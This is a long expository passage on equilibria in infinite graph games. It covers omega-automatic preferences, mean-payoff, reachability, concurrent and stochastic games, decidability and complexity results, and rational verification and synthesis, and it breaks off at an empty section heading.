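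Discounted sums also give omega-automatic preferences if, for example, each reward counts half as much as the one before. Suguman Bansal, Swarat Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi proved that long-run averages do not give such preferences in general.

The definition allows inconsistent preferences. Suppose a designer compares three protocols by cost, speed and reliability, and prefers whichever of two protocols is better on at least two criteria. From best to worst, the ranking is *A*, *B*, *C* on cost, *B*, *C*, *A* on speed, and *C*, *A*, *B* on reliability. The designer then prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. If the designer has to pick one protocol and nobody else moves, there is no Nash equilibrium, because the designer would always prefer a different protocol to the one picked.

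Infinitely many classes can also prevent an equilibrium. In an earlier example, a single player who looped *k* times before leaving got a payoff of *k*, so the player could always gain by looping once more.

A player has no reason to switch to a play that is incomparable with the current one. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin considered a stricter definition, in which every deviation must lead to a play that is at most as good as the current one. They rejected it because a game in which a single player chooses between two incomparable plays would then have no equilibrium.

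### When a Nash equilibrium exists

Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin prove that a Nash equilibrium with finite memory exists if every player's preference is transitive and sorts the plays into finitely many omega-regular classes. The proof first ranks incomparable classes arbitrarily, without reversing any existing preference. A player who cannot gain under the completed ranking cannot gain under the original one either.

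The rest of the argument extends the one for win-or-lose games. On the product of the arena with the automata for the classes, each vertex has a value for each player, which is the best class that the player can secure from there against all the others. This value exists because the objective of reaching at least a given class is determined.

Each player can follow a strategy that secures the value of the current vertex, and switch to a better one whenever the token reaches a vertex with a higher value for that player. There are finitely many classes, so each player switches finitely often and ends up with at least the highest value on the play. The others can threaten to hold a deviating player to the value of the vertex where the deviation happened, so nobody gains by deviating.

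A designer can check the conditions of this theorem in polynomial time from the automaton, including whether the number of classes is finite.

### Searching for a Nash equilibrium

If the conditions fail, an algorithm has to search for an equilibrium. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin reduce this search to a three-player game. One prover builds the proposed outcome edge by edge, a challenger may make some player deviate, and a second prover responds for the remaining players. The first prover must not see the deviation, or it could change the rest of the proposed outcome to make the deviation look unprofitable. This hidden information makes the game slow to solve, with a running time doubly exponential in the number of players.

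Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026), in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, found a more efficient method, in which an alternating automaton reads a proposed outcome. At each vertex, the automaton sends out copies that follow the owner's possible deviations while still reading the outcome for comparison. Because the outcome is a fixed input, it cannot change in response to the deviation. The automaton has polynomial size, and deciding whether it accepts at least one play takes polynomial space.

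The problem is PSPACE-complete, with or without constraints on the outcome. It is already PSPACE-hard for one player, where the question is whether some play has no better alternative. Checking a single proposed lasso only requires solving one zero-sum parity game for each player, so it is in both NP and coNP.

### Subgame perfection with finitely many payoffs

In *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (September 2026), Bruyère and colleagues study subgame-perfect equilibria. Each player has a finite set of payoffs and, for each payoff, a parity automaton that recognizes the plays that give it. A player may prefer any payoff to any other, and these preferences may be cyclic. They are exactly the omega-automatic preferences that an automaton could decide by reading the two plays separately and then comparing the results.

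The algorithm solves the game in which Prover announces a payoff for each player and Challenger makes players deviate. If the same player deviates several times in a row, the game keeps track of all payoffs that Prover has announced for that player in the meantime. Prover may not announce a new payoff that the player prefers to at least one of them. With an ordinary ranking, the latest announcement would suffice, because it could never be better than the earlier ones. With circular preferences, a payoff may be no better than the latest one but still better than an earlier one.

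The constrained existence problem is EXPTIME-complete. It takes exponential time in the worst case because an algorithm has to follow all the players' automata at once.

The hardness proof uses two players, Eve and Adam, who simulate a computation on a tape with *n* cells. In each round Eve writes down the tape, and one of the two chooses the next step. Either can stop the game by accusing the other of an error. Their preferences reward correct accusations and punish false ones, so neither gains by cheating. An automaton checking the whole tape would need exponentially many states, so Adam has to name the cell that Eve got wrong. A small automaton for that cell then checks the accusation.

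| How the input describes preferences | Nash | Subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| One automaton per payoff, any number of payoffs | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete, even for two players |
| One automaton per payoff, fixed number of payoffs per player | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete, even for three payoffs per player |
| One automaton that compares two plays | PSPACE-complete | unknown |

Nash equilibria are harder to find in the first row than in the last, even though the last row allows more kinds of preference, because the inputs differ in size. A single automaton that compares plays has to combine the automata for all the payoffs, which can make it exponentially larger. An algorithm that takes exponential time on the short description may therefore need only polynomial space on the long one.

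Bruyère and colleagues conjecture that the problem with the unknown entry is undecidable. An algorithm would have to compare plays in different branches of the tree of histories, and a similar requirement makes a related synthesis problem undecidable.

### Long-run averages

In a mean-payoff game, each edge gives each player a reward, and a player's payoff is the long-run average of their rewards. If the average keeps fluctuating, the payoff is the lowest level to which it keeps returning. There may be infinitely many payoffs, but a finite arena has finitely many vertices and therefore finitely many values. A player thus has to switch strategies only finitely often, so the existence argument for Nash equilibria still works. However, a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not exist.

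The standard example goes back to a 2003 paper by Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille, and Brice and colleagues give a mean-payoff version that fits the exit game. On each move, player 1 gets 1 at *e1*, both players get 2 at *e2*, and player 2 gets 3 while the token goes back and forth. Player 2's reward at *e1* and player 1's reward while the token goes back and forth only have to be low, so we set them to 0.

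| Where the play ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *e1*, because player 1 exits | 1 | 0 |
| *e2*, because player 2 exits | 2 | 2 |
| nowhere, because nobody exits | 0 | 3 |

The players rank these results as they do in the earlier version of the exit game, the one that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium outcomes from *p* are the play on which player 1 exits at once and all the plays on which player 2 eventually exits.

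None of the four memoryless profiles is subgame-perfect.

| Player 1 at *p* | Player 2 at *q* | Who gains by changing alone |
|---|---|---|
| exits | exits | player 1, by waiting (2 instead of 1) |
| waits | exits | player 2, by waiting (3 instead of 2) |
| waits | waits | player 1, by exiting (1 instead of 0) |
| exits | waits | player 2, by exiting at *q* (2 instead of 0) |

Each change leads to the profile in the next row, and the last change leads back to the first row. Strategies with memory give no subgame-perfect equilibrium either. Suppose there were one, with or without memory.

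1. After any history that ends at *q*, the play must end in *e2*. If it ended in *e1*, player 2 would get 0 and could get 2 by exiting at once. If it went on forever, player 1 would get 0 and could get 1 by exiting.
2. Player 1 therefore never exits. Waiting brings the token to *q*, and from there player 1 gets 2, whereas exiting gives 1.
3. Since player 1 never exits, player 2 can get 3 by waiting forever and will not exit for 2. The play from *q* then never ends in *e2*, which contradicts step 1.

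Negotiation leads to the same conclusion, because the requirements rise until no play satisfies them.

| After round | Player 1 requires at *p* | Player 2 requires at *q* | Reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | each player can exit |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | player 2 must plan to exit, so player 1 can wait |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | player 1 no longer exits for 1, so player 2 can wait forever |
| 4 | +∞ | +∞ | no play gives player 1 at least 2 and player 2 at least 3 |

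This cannot happen when players only win or lose. A player who can secure a win has nothing better to hope for, so the others can rely on that player's plan. In this game, player 2 can secure 2 by exiting, so player 1 waits. But once player 1 is sure to wait, player 2 wants 3. Only the order of the three results matters, so the problem does not depend on the payoffs being averages.

### Approximate equilibria and endless negotiation

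One response is to accept an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. If player 1 always waits and player 2 always exits, no player can gain more than 1 by deviating, so these strategies form such an equilibrium for ε = 1. None exists for smaller ε, because every gain in the three-step argument is at least 1.

*The Complexity of SPEs in Mean-payoff Games* (2022) states that the outcomes of these approximate equilibria are the plays consistent with the least requirement whose values increase by at most ε in a round of negotiation.

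With win-or-lose payoffs, negotiation takes at most one round per vertex, but in a mean-payoff game it may go on forever. In an example by Brice and colleagues, player 2 can punish player 1 only by mixing a loop that pays (1, 0) with a loop that pays (2, 2). If player 2 requires an average of *r*, the play must spend a fraction *r*/2 of the time in the second loop, which gives player 1 an average of 1 + *r*/2. The same holds with the players swapped, so both requirements rise from 1 to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, without ever reaching 2.

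Brice and colleagues get around this by computing a finite description of the whole negotiation function, which consists of finitely many linear pieces, and using it to find the function's least fixed point. Their first algorithm took doubly exponential time. Brice shows that the constrained existence problem is NP-complete, as it is for parity games.

Finite memory is always enough for omega-regular objectives, but another example by Brice and colleagues requires infinite memory. Two players each own one vertex, and each can keep the token or pass it to the other. A player who keeps it gets a payoff of 0 and the other gets 1, while passing it back and forth gives both players 2.

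Suppose the players agree that player 1 keeps the token for half of all moves and that they pass it back and forth the rest of the time. Player 1 gets 1 on average and player 2 gets 1.5. Player 1 would do better by always passing the token on, so player 2 needs a threat to deter this. Player 2 could threaten to keep the token forever, which would limit player 1 to an average of 1, but player 2 would then get an average of 0, so the threat is not credible.

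Instead, player 2 keeps the token until player 1's average so far is very close to 1, and then both return to the agreement. A finite punishment does not hurt player 2 in the long run. If player 1 deviates again and again, the average keeps returning almost to 1, so player 1 gains nothing. But the longer the play has lasted, the more moves it takes to bring the average down, so player 2 needs ever longer punishments, which are impossible with finite memory.

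### Arriving soon

In a quantitative reachability game, each player wants to reach a goal in as few moves as possible, and never reaching it counts as taking infinitely many moves. Adding arrival times to the threat game gives player 2 a reason to threaten to move from *b* to *y*, because player 2 now reaches a goal after one move if the token goes to *s* but after two if it goes to *x*. The threat is still not credible, and the only subgame-perfect outcome is still the play that ends in *x*.

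Brihaye and colleagues proved in 2012 that every quantitative reachability game, with any number of players, has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. One way to see this is to stop the game after *n* moves and treat every goal not yet reached as missed. Backward induction then gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium for each *n*.

Only finitely many moves are possible after any history, so infinitely many of these equilibria agree on the first move. Among those, infinitely many agree after every history of one move, and so on. These shared choices form a strategy profile for the infinite game.

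This profile is subgame-perfect because the costs, suitably rescaled, are continuous. For continuous costs, it is enough to check changes of one move at a time. If a player could gain from such a change, they could also gain in one of the stopped games, because the resulting costs are nearly fixed after finitely many moves. This would contradict the choice of equilibria in those games.

The failure in the mean-payoff exit game depends on a jump in player 2's payoff, from 2 for exiting, even after a million rounds, to 3 for never exiting. A player who wants to reach a target soon faces no such jump.

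Secure equilibria are harder to guarantee. Brihaye and colleagues showed that two-player games always have a strategy profile that is a secure equilibrium after every history. They left open whether a secure equilibrium always exists with more players, but gave an algorithm that decides in exponential space whether a given game has one.

If the players want to reach their goals as late as possible, even a Nash equilibrium may not exist. For example, a single player may always be able to gain by looping once more before reaching the goal.

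## Simultaneous moves and chance

Every existence theorem so far assumes that one player moves at a time, and most assume that nothing is random. Real systems often break both assumptions. For example, two devices that share a radio channel may decide at the same time whether to transmit, and the channel may lose messages at random.

In a concurrent game, all players choose an action at once, and the combination of actions determines the next vertex. Turn-based games are the special case where at most one player has more than one action available at each vertex. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two devices that each have enough energy for one transmission. If both transmit in the same time slot, both fail. In every Nash equilibrium they use different slots, and both succeed. Simultaneous choices also arise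 in timed systems. If each player picks a delay and the player with the shortest delay moves next, nobody knows beforehand whose turn it will be.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. In a reachability version of the game, a token starts at a vertex *m*, moves to *w1* if the pennies match or to *w2* if they differ, and then stays there forever. Player 1 wins if the token reaches *w1*, and player 2 wins if it reaches *w2*.

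This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Whatever the two players show, one of them loses and would have won by showing the other side. The existence proof for turn-based games relied on determinacy, which fails here because neither player can force a win with a pure strategy. If both players toss their coins, each wins with probability ½ whatever the other does, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

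Randomizing does not always help. Suppose a smuggler wants to sail home and a patrol boat has fuel for one trip. In each round, both simultaneously choose whether to stay in harbour or go out. If both go out, the patrol catches the smuggler. If only the smuggler goes out, the smuggler gets home. If only the patrol goes out, it uses up its fuel and the smuggler can sail home in the next round. The patrol wins if the smuggler never gets home.

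A smuggler who sails with probability 1% in each round, until the patrol has used its fuel, wins with probability at least 99%. Smaller probabilities do better, so in a Nash equilibrium the smuggler would have to win with probability 1. But no strategy guarantees this. A smuggler who never sails never gets home, and if the smuggler might sail, the patrol can go out in the first round in which that could happen and have some chance of catching the smuggler. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Bouyer and colleagues cite a proof by Krishnendu Chatterjee that two-player concurrent games with Büchi objectives, such as this one, always have approximate equilibria.

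Simultaneous moves also separate the two equilibrium concepts in a new way. Suppose a third player moves first and can either end the game and win or send the token to *m*. There is a pure Nash equilibrium in which the third player ends the game. But no pure profile is subgame-perfect, because player 1 or player 2 would gain by switching at *m*.

### Punishing an unknown deviator

In a turn-based game, everyone can see who deviated from the agreed play. In a concurrent game, several players may have been able to cause the same deviation. The players can still identify the deviator if they see each other's actions, but Bouyer and colleagues assume that they see only the vertices, because participants in a distributed system often observe the effects of actions but not the actions themselves.

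Suppose players 2 and 3 choose at the same time whether to comply or defect. If both comply, the token goes to *home*, where only player 1 wins. Otherwise it goes to *court*, where player 1 must move it to *x2*, where only player 2 wins, or to *x3*, where only player 3 wins. In the turn-based version of this game, player 1 could sustain *home* by remembering who had sent the token to *court*. With simultaneous moves, player 1 cannot know who defected. If player 1 plans to move to *x2*, player 2 gains by defecting, and if player 1 plans to move to *x3*, player 3 does. If player 1 tosses a coin to decide, both of them have a chance to win by defecting.

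If *court* also had an edge to a vertex where players 2 and 3 both lose, the threat to go there would sustain *home*. A punishment must therefore work against every player who might have deviated.

Bouyer and colleagues call these players suspects. A player is a suspect if that player could have caused everything that has happened while all the others kept to their strategies. Later moves can rule out a suspect. For example, if the token departs from the plan again in a way that only player 3 could have caused, player 2 is no longer a suspect, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player.

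The suspect game tests whether a given play π is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium. It is a turn-based game between Eve, who defends π, and Adam, who looks for a profitable deviation. At the start, all players of the original game are suspects.

1. Eve proposes an action for every player.
2. Adam either accepts, in which case the suspects stay the same, or moves the token to a different vertex. After such a move, only the suspects who could have brought the token there by changing their own action remain.
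3. The game continues in this way from the new vertex.

Eve wins if every player who loses on π and remains a suspect forever also loses on the resulting play. The play π is a Nash equilibrium outcome exactly when Eve can propose actions that produce π and still win wherever Adam first departs from them.

In matching pennies, Eve has to propose that the pennies match to produce the play that ends in *w1*. Adam then moves the token to *w2*. Either player could have caused this, so player 2 remains a suspect. Player 2 loses on the tested play but wins at *w2*, so Eve loses. In a turn-based game, a deviation leaves only one suspect, and the rest of the suspect game is the coalition game against that player.

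With *p* players there are 2ᵖ possible sets of suspects, but the suspect game is only polynomially larger than the original game. This is because if *k* players are suspects after a departure, each had at least two actions at that vertex, so the input, which lists where each combination of actions leads, has at least 2ᵏ entries. If the input instead describes the moves by compact formulas, the constrained existence problem is PSPACE-hard even for reachability, safety and Büchi objectives. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) also builds on the suspect game.

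With the full list as input, the constrained existence problem for pure Nash equilibria is as hard as in turn-based games for reachability, safety, Büchi, co-Büchi and Muller objectives. For parity objectives it is harder, and is complete for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with one batch of queries to an NP oracle.

Deciding whether a game has any pure equilibrium can be equally hard, because the problem of whether player 1 wins in some pure equilibrium reduces to it. The reduction adds a new player who wins every play of the original game, and begins with a round of matching pennies between player 1 and the new player. If the pennies match, the game stops, player 1 wins and the new player loses. If they differ, the original game starts. In a pure equilibrium the pennies must differ, since otherwise the new player would switch. Player 1 must then win the original game,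 or player 1 would switch. The extended game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the original game has one in which player 1 wins.

Bouyer and colleagues' construction for Nash equilibria does not carry over directly to subgame-perfect equilibria. Eve chooses the punishers' moves without having to consider their objectives, so she can use threats that are not credible. She also wins automatically once no suspects are left, whereas a subgame-perfect equilibrium must specify equilibrium play after those histories too.

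### Adding chance

In a stochastic game, players again move one at a time, but some vertices belong to no player. When the token reaches one of them, a fixed probability distribution determines the next edge. Each player still either wins or loses each play, and payoffs are again probabilities of winning.

Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, prove that a pure Nash equilibrium with finite memory exists if the objectives are omega-regular. The proof combines optimal play with threats, as in games without chance. With chance, the value of a vertex for a player is the highest probability of winning that the player can guarantee from there, and the strategies must guarantee the value of the current vertex throughout the play.

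Their proof corrects a mistake in the 2004 proof by Chatterjee and colleagues, which required the strategies to be optimal only from the start. Suppose player 1 can move to a vertex where player 2 chooses between the payoffs (1, 0) and (1, 1). Player 2 cannot guarantee a payoff above 0 from the start, because player 1 might go elsewhere. Choosing (1, 0) is therefore optimal for player 2 from the start, but no equilibrium has payoffs (1, 0), since player 2 would switch to (1, 1).

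For subgame-perfect equilibria the theorem fails. An example is the exit game with a coin toss after each exit.

| Where the play ends | Player 1's chance of winning | Player 2's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| *e1*, because player 1 exits | ½ | 0 |
| *e2*, because player 2 exits | 1 | ½ |
| nowhere, because nobody exits | 0 | 1 |

These payoffs are half of those in an earlier version of the game that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies. Allowing randomized strategies does not produce one either. Suppose there were a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and consider how player 1 acts as long as player 2 keeps waiting.

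- Suppose that, from some point on, the probability that player 1 ever exits is less than ½. Player 2 then has more than an even chance of winning by waiting forever, and so never exits from there on. But in that case player 1 should exit at once, with certainty.
- If there is no such point, player 1 is certain to exit sooner or later. Player 2 can then win only by exiting, and has to do so before the next point at which player 1 might exit. But player 1 then has no reason to exit at any of these points. If player 1 waits, player 2 will exit before the next one, and player 1 wins with probability 1 instead of ½.

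A game with chance moves in which each play is either a win or a loss for each player always has a Nash equilibrium, but it may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

### A question no algorithm can answer

The constrained existence problem is sometimes computationally hard in games without chance, but an algorithm can solve it. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that adding chance makes the problem undecidable. No algorithm can determine whether player 1 wins with probability 1 in some Nash equilibrium, even if there are only ten players and each wins by reaching certain end vertices.

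The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs that store two whole numbers and can add 1 to a number, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is zero. These machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide in general whether one runs forever. For each machine, Ummels and Wojtczak construct a game in which player 1 wins with probability 1 in some equilibrium exactly when the machine runs forever.

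Player 2 chooses the machine's instructions and player 1 maintains the counters. The game represents a counter with value *i* by the probability *c* = 2⁻ⁱ, so adding 1 halves *c* and subtracting 1 doubles it. After each step, the game tests the first counter with probability ¼, tests the second with probability ¼, and continues to the next step with probability ½. The game ends with a test, in which player 1 produces the probability *c* by staying in a loop for *i* rounds, each of which the token survives with probability ½.

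The other eight players are inspectors, who work in pairs of one *A* and one *B*. Exactly one member of a pair wins when a test of their counter ends the game. Such a test happens with probability ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½, so the two inspectors' chances add up to ½. Either inspector can also quit, in which case *A* wins with probability ⅓ and *B* with probability ⅙, but players 1 and 2 lose. If player 1 is to win with probability 1, the inspectors must all stay, so staying must give *A* a chance of at least ⅓ and *B* at least ⅙. Since these minimums also add up to ½, *A*'s chance must be exactly ⅓.

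This forces player 1 to update the counter correctly. The game goes on for two more steps with probability ¼, and *A*'s chance is then ⅓ again. The tests in the current step and the next one must therefore contribute ⅓ − ¼ · ⅓ = ¼. If the next instruction adds 1, they contribute ¼(1 − *c*/4) + *c*′/8, where *c*′ is the probability after the addition. This equals ¼ only if *c*′ = *c*/2. For any other *c*′, *A* or *B* gains by quitting.

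The remaining instructions work similarly, and odd and even steps have separate pairs of inspectors. Player 1 can win with probability 1 only if the correct computation never ends.

If the machine adds 1 forever, player 1 has to produce the probabilities 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which takes unlimited memory. Finite memory was always enough in games without chance, but in a variant of this game, player 1 wins with probability 1 in a pure equilibrium and with probability 0 in every equilibrium with finite memory.

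The problem remains undecidable if the players may use only pure strategies or only finite memory. It also remains undecidable without chance if the players move simultaneously and may randomize. According to Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, it becomes decidable when there is neither chance nor randomization by the players, as in the suspect game. They add that the undecidability proof is easy to adapt to subgame-perfect equilibria. The constrained problem is therefore undecidable for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria, although the two concepts differ in whether an equilibrium must exist. Ummels and Wojtczak left the two-player case open but considered it plausible that it is decidable.

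### Sure wins and sure losses

The undecidability proof depends on the inspectors' intermediate chances of ⅓ and ⅙. Ummels and Wojtczak show that the problem becomes decidable if the input specifies which players must win with probability 1 and all the others must lose with probability 1.

The condition is similar to the one for games without chance. The players must be able to produce the desired result while avoiding every vertex where a loser could guarantee a positive chance of winning. An algorithm can delete these vertices and then treat all the players as one, since the threats deter any deviation. For parity objectives, Ummels and Wojtczak reduce the rest to solving zero-sum parity games, so the 2026 polynomial-time algorithms for those games make this problem solvable in polynomial time too.

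The threats need not be credible. For example, in the threat game, which is a special case without chance, the outcome *s* passes the test but is not subgame-perfect.

### Stationary strategies

If the players may use only stationary strategies, a profile consists of finitely many unknown probabilities. An algorithm can express the equilibrium conditions as polynomial equations and inequalities and check with polynomial memory whether they have a solution. The solutions may be irrational. Ummels and Wojtczak describe a four-player game with a chance probability *p* in which one player's best payoff is √*p* among the stationary equilibria where another player wins with probability 1.

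The method also works for subgame-perfect equilibria with prefix-independent objectives. The system already contains each player's payoff from every vertex and the best payoff that player can get by deviating. It compares these two numbers only at the starting vertex for a Nash equilibrium, but at every vertex for a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Henzinger and Thejaswini object that the restriction is unrealistic in applications such as robot control, because a robot would have to act the same way every time it returned to a place. Adding the necessary memory to the arena can make it much larger. They also report a 2025 result by Ali Asadi, Brice and two colleagues that, for approximate stationary equilibria, a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem if it can call a solver for NP problems.

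### Approximate equilibria

Henzinger and Thejaswini's own algorithm does not restrict the players' strategies. It applies to stopping games, in which the token reaches an end vertex with probability 1 whatever the players do. The players may move simultaneously, and the end vertices can give any payoffs. The exact problem is undecidable even for these games.

The algorithm must answer yes if some Nash equilibrium meets the payoff bounds. It must answer no if every approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, has some payoff more than ε outside the bounds. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable. The counter construction fails under this tolerance, because an inspector would no longer quit over an error that lowers its payoff by less than ε, and errors in large counter values lower it by almost nothing.

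The method has three steps.

1. Cut off the memory. In a game with *N* non-final vertices and smallest chance probability *q*, the probability that the game is still running after *kN* moves is at most (1 − *q*ᴺ)ᵏ. With three such vertices and fair coins, it is less than 0.001 after 156 moves. From then on, the players can use memoryless strategies without changing the payoffs much.
2. Describe each strategy profile by two numbers per player, the player's payoff and the most that the player could get by deviating.
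3. Divide the space of these numbers into small cubes, and work backwards one move at a time to find which cubes the players can reach.

The algorithm takes time exponential in the size of the game but polynomial in the number of digits of ε. The problem is PSPACE-hard even for turn-based games. For games that may go on forever, it is not yet known whether the approximate problem is decidable. The algorithm checks for profitable deviations only from the start of the game, so it finds Nash equilibria and not subgame-perfect ones.

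### Optimists and pessimists

Changing what the players want can also restore decidability. In an extreme risk-sensitive equilibrium, each player is either an optimist, who cares only about the best payoff that has positive probability, or a pessimist, who cares only about the worst such payoff. If each play is either won or lost, an optimist is satisfied with any positive probability of winning, while a pessimist is satisfied only by winning with probability 1.

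The counter construction fails because the exact probabilities no longer matter, only which results are possible. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini proved in 2025 that the constrained existence problem is NP-complete for turn-based games. Brice adds that the problem is P-complete if all players are optimists. Henzinger and Thejaswini extended NP-completeness to concurrent stopping games in 2026.

Their proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. While nobody has deviated, the players remember whose promised best or worst result must still be possible from the current position. After a deviation, they remember whom they are punishing. Punishment is harder when the punishers move simultaneously, because they cannot toss a shared coin and so cannot act as a single opponent. The proof relies on another 2026 result, that memoryless strategies with independent coin tosses are enough for the punishers.

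The exit game with coin tosses again has a subgame-perfect equilibrium when the players share an extreme attitude. If both are optimists, player 1 can always wait and player 2 can always exit, because both then have some chance of winning. If both are pessimists, they can wait forever, because player 2 then wins for certain and player 1 would not be certain to win by exiting. Henzinger and Thejaswini suggest studying the subgame-perfect version of these equilibria in general. They also propose less extreme attitudes, such as ignoring bad results below a given probability.

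## Designing and checking systems of self-interested agents

A designer rarely controls every program that uses a system. Software agents trade, route messages and steer vehicles for different users, and each pursues its user's goal. Rational verification checks how such a system will behave if every agent acts in its own interest. Rational synthesis searches for a strategy that lets one component, such as a server, achieve its goal when all the other agents act in their own interest.

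Model checking, the standard method of verification, tests whether a property holds on every play. This can be too strict, because some plays occur only if an agent acts against its own goal. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, therefore check whether a property holds on the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, or of every one. They write properties and goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), which expresses statements about infinite sequences, such as "a grant eventually follows every request". Every LTL formula describes an omega-regular objective.

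### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

In the threat game, player 1 moves from *a* to *s* or *b*, and player 2 moves from *b* to *x* or *y*. The plays ending in *s* and *x* are both Nash outcomes, but only the one ending in *x* is a subgame-perfect outcome. Checking a property of this game can therefore give different results under the two equilibrium concepts.

| Property | Nash equilibria | Subgame-perfect equilibria |
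|---|---|---|
| The token reaches *x* | holds in some, fails in others | holds in all |
| The token reaches *s* | holds in some, fails in others | fails in all |
| The token never reaches *y* | holds in all | holds in all |

If the agents play some equilibrium, a property that holds in every equilibrium is guaranteed, while one that holds in only some equilibria is merely possible. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so a property that holds in all Nash equilibria also holds in all subgame-perfect ones, and a property that holds in some subgame-perfect equilibrium also holds in some Nash equilibrium.

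The same algorithm can check whether some equilibrium satisfies a property and whether all of them do, since a property holds in every equilibrium exactly when its negation holds in none. Brice and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria with parity objectives and an LTL property. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* gives the same complexity for Nash equilibria when the agents maximize long-run averages. If the agents' goals are also LTL formulas, even deciding whether a game with simultaneous moves has a Nash equilibrium takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, because the parity automata for the goals can be doubly exponential in size.

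Often the designer has already written one component and wants to know whether it is good enough. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* treats this component as a player called Leader, whose strategy is given by a finite machine. The component is good enough if Leader's objective holds in every rational response, meaning every equilibrium among the other players while Leader follows the machine. The method builds the machine's memory into the arena and keeps only the edges that the machine allows at Leader's vertices. It then checks whether the objective holds in every equilibrium of the resulting game.

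For parity objectives, this problem is coNP-complete for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria, because an equilibrium in which Leader loses is a counterexample with a short proof. The machine may also leave some choices open, as a protocol standard does, and the check then covers every way of making those choices.

A strategy of Leader passes the test trivially when no rational response to it exists. In the version of the exit game with long-run averages, the payoffs are (1, 0) if player 1 exits, (2, 2) if player 2 exits and (0, 3) if nobody does, and there is no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose that Leader sends the token into this game and wants somebody to exit. The strategy passes because there is no subgame-perfect response that could violate this objective, and it would pass for any other objective too.

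Brice and colleagues close the loophole by testing Leader's strategy against the most rational responses possible, meaning the approximate equilibria with the smallest tolerance ε that any response achieves. In this game the smallest ε is 1. If both players always wait, player 1 could gain 1 by exiting and player 2 could gain nothing, so always waiting is one of these responses and Leader's strategy now fails. With long-run averages, an algorithm that can call a solver for NP problems can solve the revised problem in polynomial time. For parity objectives the two definitions agree, because every strategy of Leader has a subgame-perfect response.

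### Suggesting an equilibrium or surviving all of them

In rational synthesis the strategy is not given, and the task is to find one. The system, player 0, fixes its strategy before the play starts. The other agents then play an equilibrium among themselves, so nobody asks whether the system could gain by deviating. There are two versions:

- In cooperative synthesis, the system also suggests a strategy to each agent. It succeeds if some equilibrium response makes it win.
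- In non-cooperative synthesis, the agents choose their own equilibrium. The system succeeds only if it wins in every equilibrium response.

Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig introduced the cooperative version in *Rational Synthesis* (2009). They reasoned that agents will follow a suggestion if they have no incentive to abandon it. For LTL goals, their method is no harder than synthesis against a hostile environment, whether the suggestion has to be a Nash equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium or a profile of dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do. Kupferman, Giuseppe Perelli and Moshe Vardi later proposed the non-cooperative version. In *The complexity of rational synthesis for concurrent games* (2017), Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard explain that this version is needed because the cooperative solution guarantees nothing if the agents settle on a different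 equilibrium from the suggested one.

We can add a system player to the threat game to see how the equilibrium concept matters. The system owns a new starting vertex, *gate*, and moves either to *a*, which enters the threat game, or to *out*, where the token stays. The system wins only if the token reaches *x*.

| System's strategy | Where Nash responses end | Where subgame-perfect responses end |
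|---|---|---|
| move to *out* | *out* | *out* |
| move to *a* | *s* or *x* | *x* |

Cooperative synthesis succeeds under both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria, because the system can enter and suggest the equilibrium that ends in *x*. Non-cooperative synthesis fails under Nash responses, because if the system enters, player 2 may threaten to move to *y*, and player 1 then has no reason to leave *s*. Under subgame-perfect responses, the system succeeds by entering.

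The concepts can differ in this way only if there are at least two other agents. If there is just one, with a win-or-lose objective, it plays alone once the system's strategy is fixed. If this agent can win, it wins in every equilibrium, and each winning play is also the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because the agent can follow that play and plan to win from every other history where winning is possible. If it cannot win, every play that the system's strategy allows is an outcome under both concepts. The system's own threats don't cause a difference either, because its strategy is fixed whether or not carrying them out is in its interest.

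A fixed strategy also lets the system make promises. *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that can be described as a shop. A customer at *home* either stays there or goes to the *shop*. At the *shop*, the system either keeps the customer waiting or moves the token to *served*. The system wins if the customer ever goes to the shop, and the customer wins if served.

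If the system's strategy is to keep the customer waiting forever, the customer loses whether they go to the shop or stay at home, so both choices are equilibrium responses. This strategy therefore solves the cooperative problem but not the non-cooperative one. If the strategy is to serve the customer, the customer can win only by going to the shop, so the system wins in every equilibrium. The system has nothing further to gain once the customer has arrived, so the promise of service works only because the system cannot change its strategy.

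The example also shows that an algorithm cannot compute the equilibrium outcomes once and then let the system play against all of them, because each strategy of the system produces a different game for the others. Before the system has chosen a strategy, the customer cannot force a win from *home*, since the system might never serve anyone. Staying at home forever therefore passes the usual test for a Nash outcome, but it is no longer a Nash outcome once the system commits to serving.

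### Finding a strategy that works against every response

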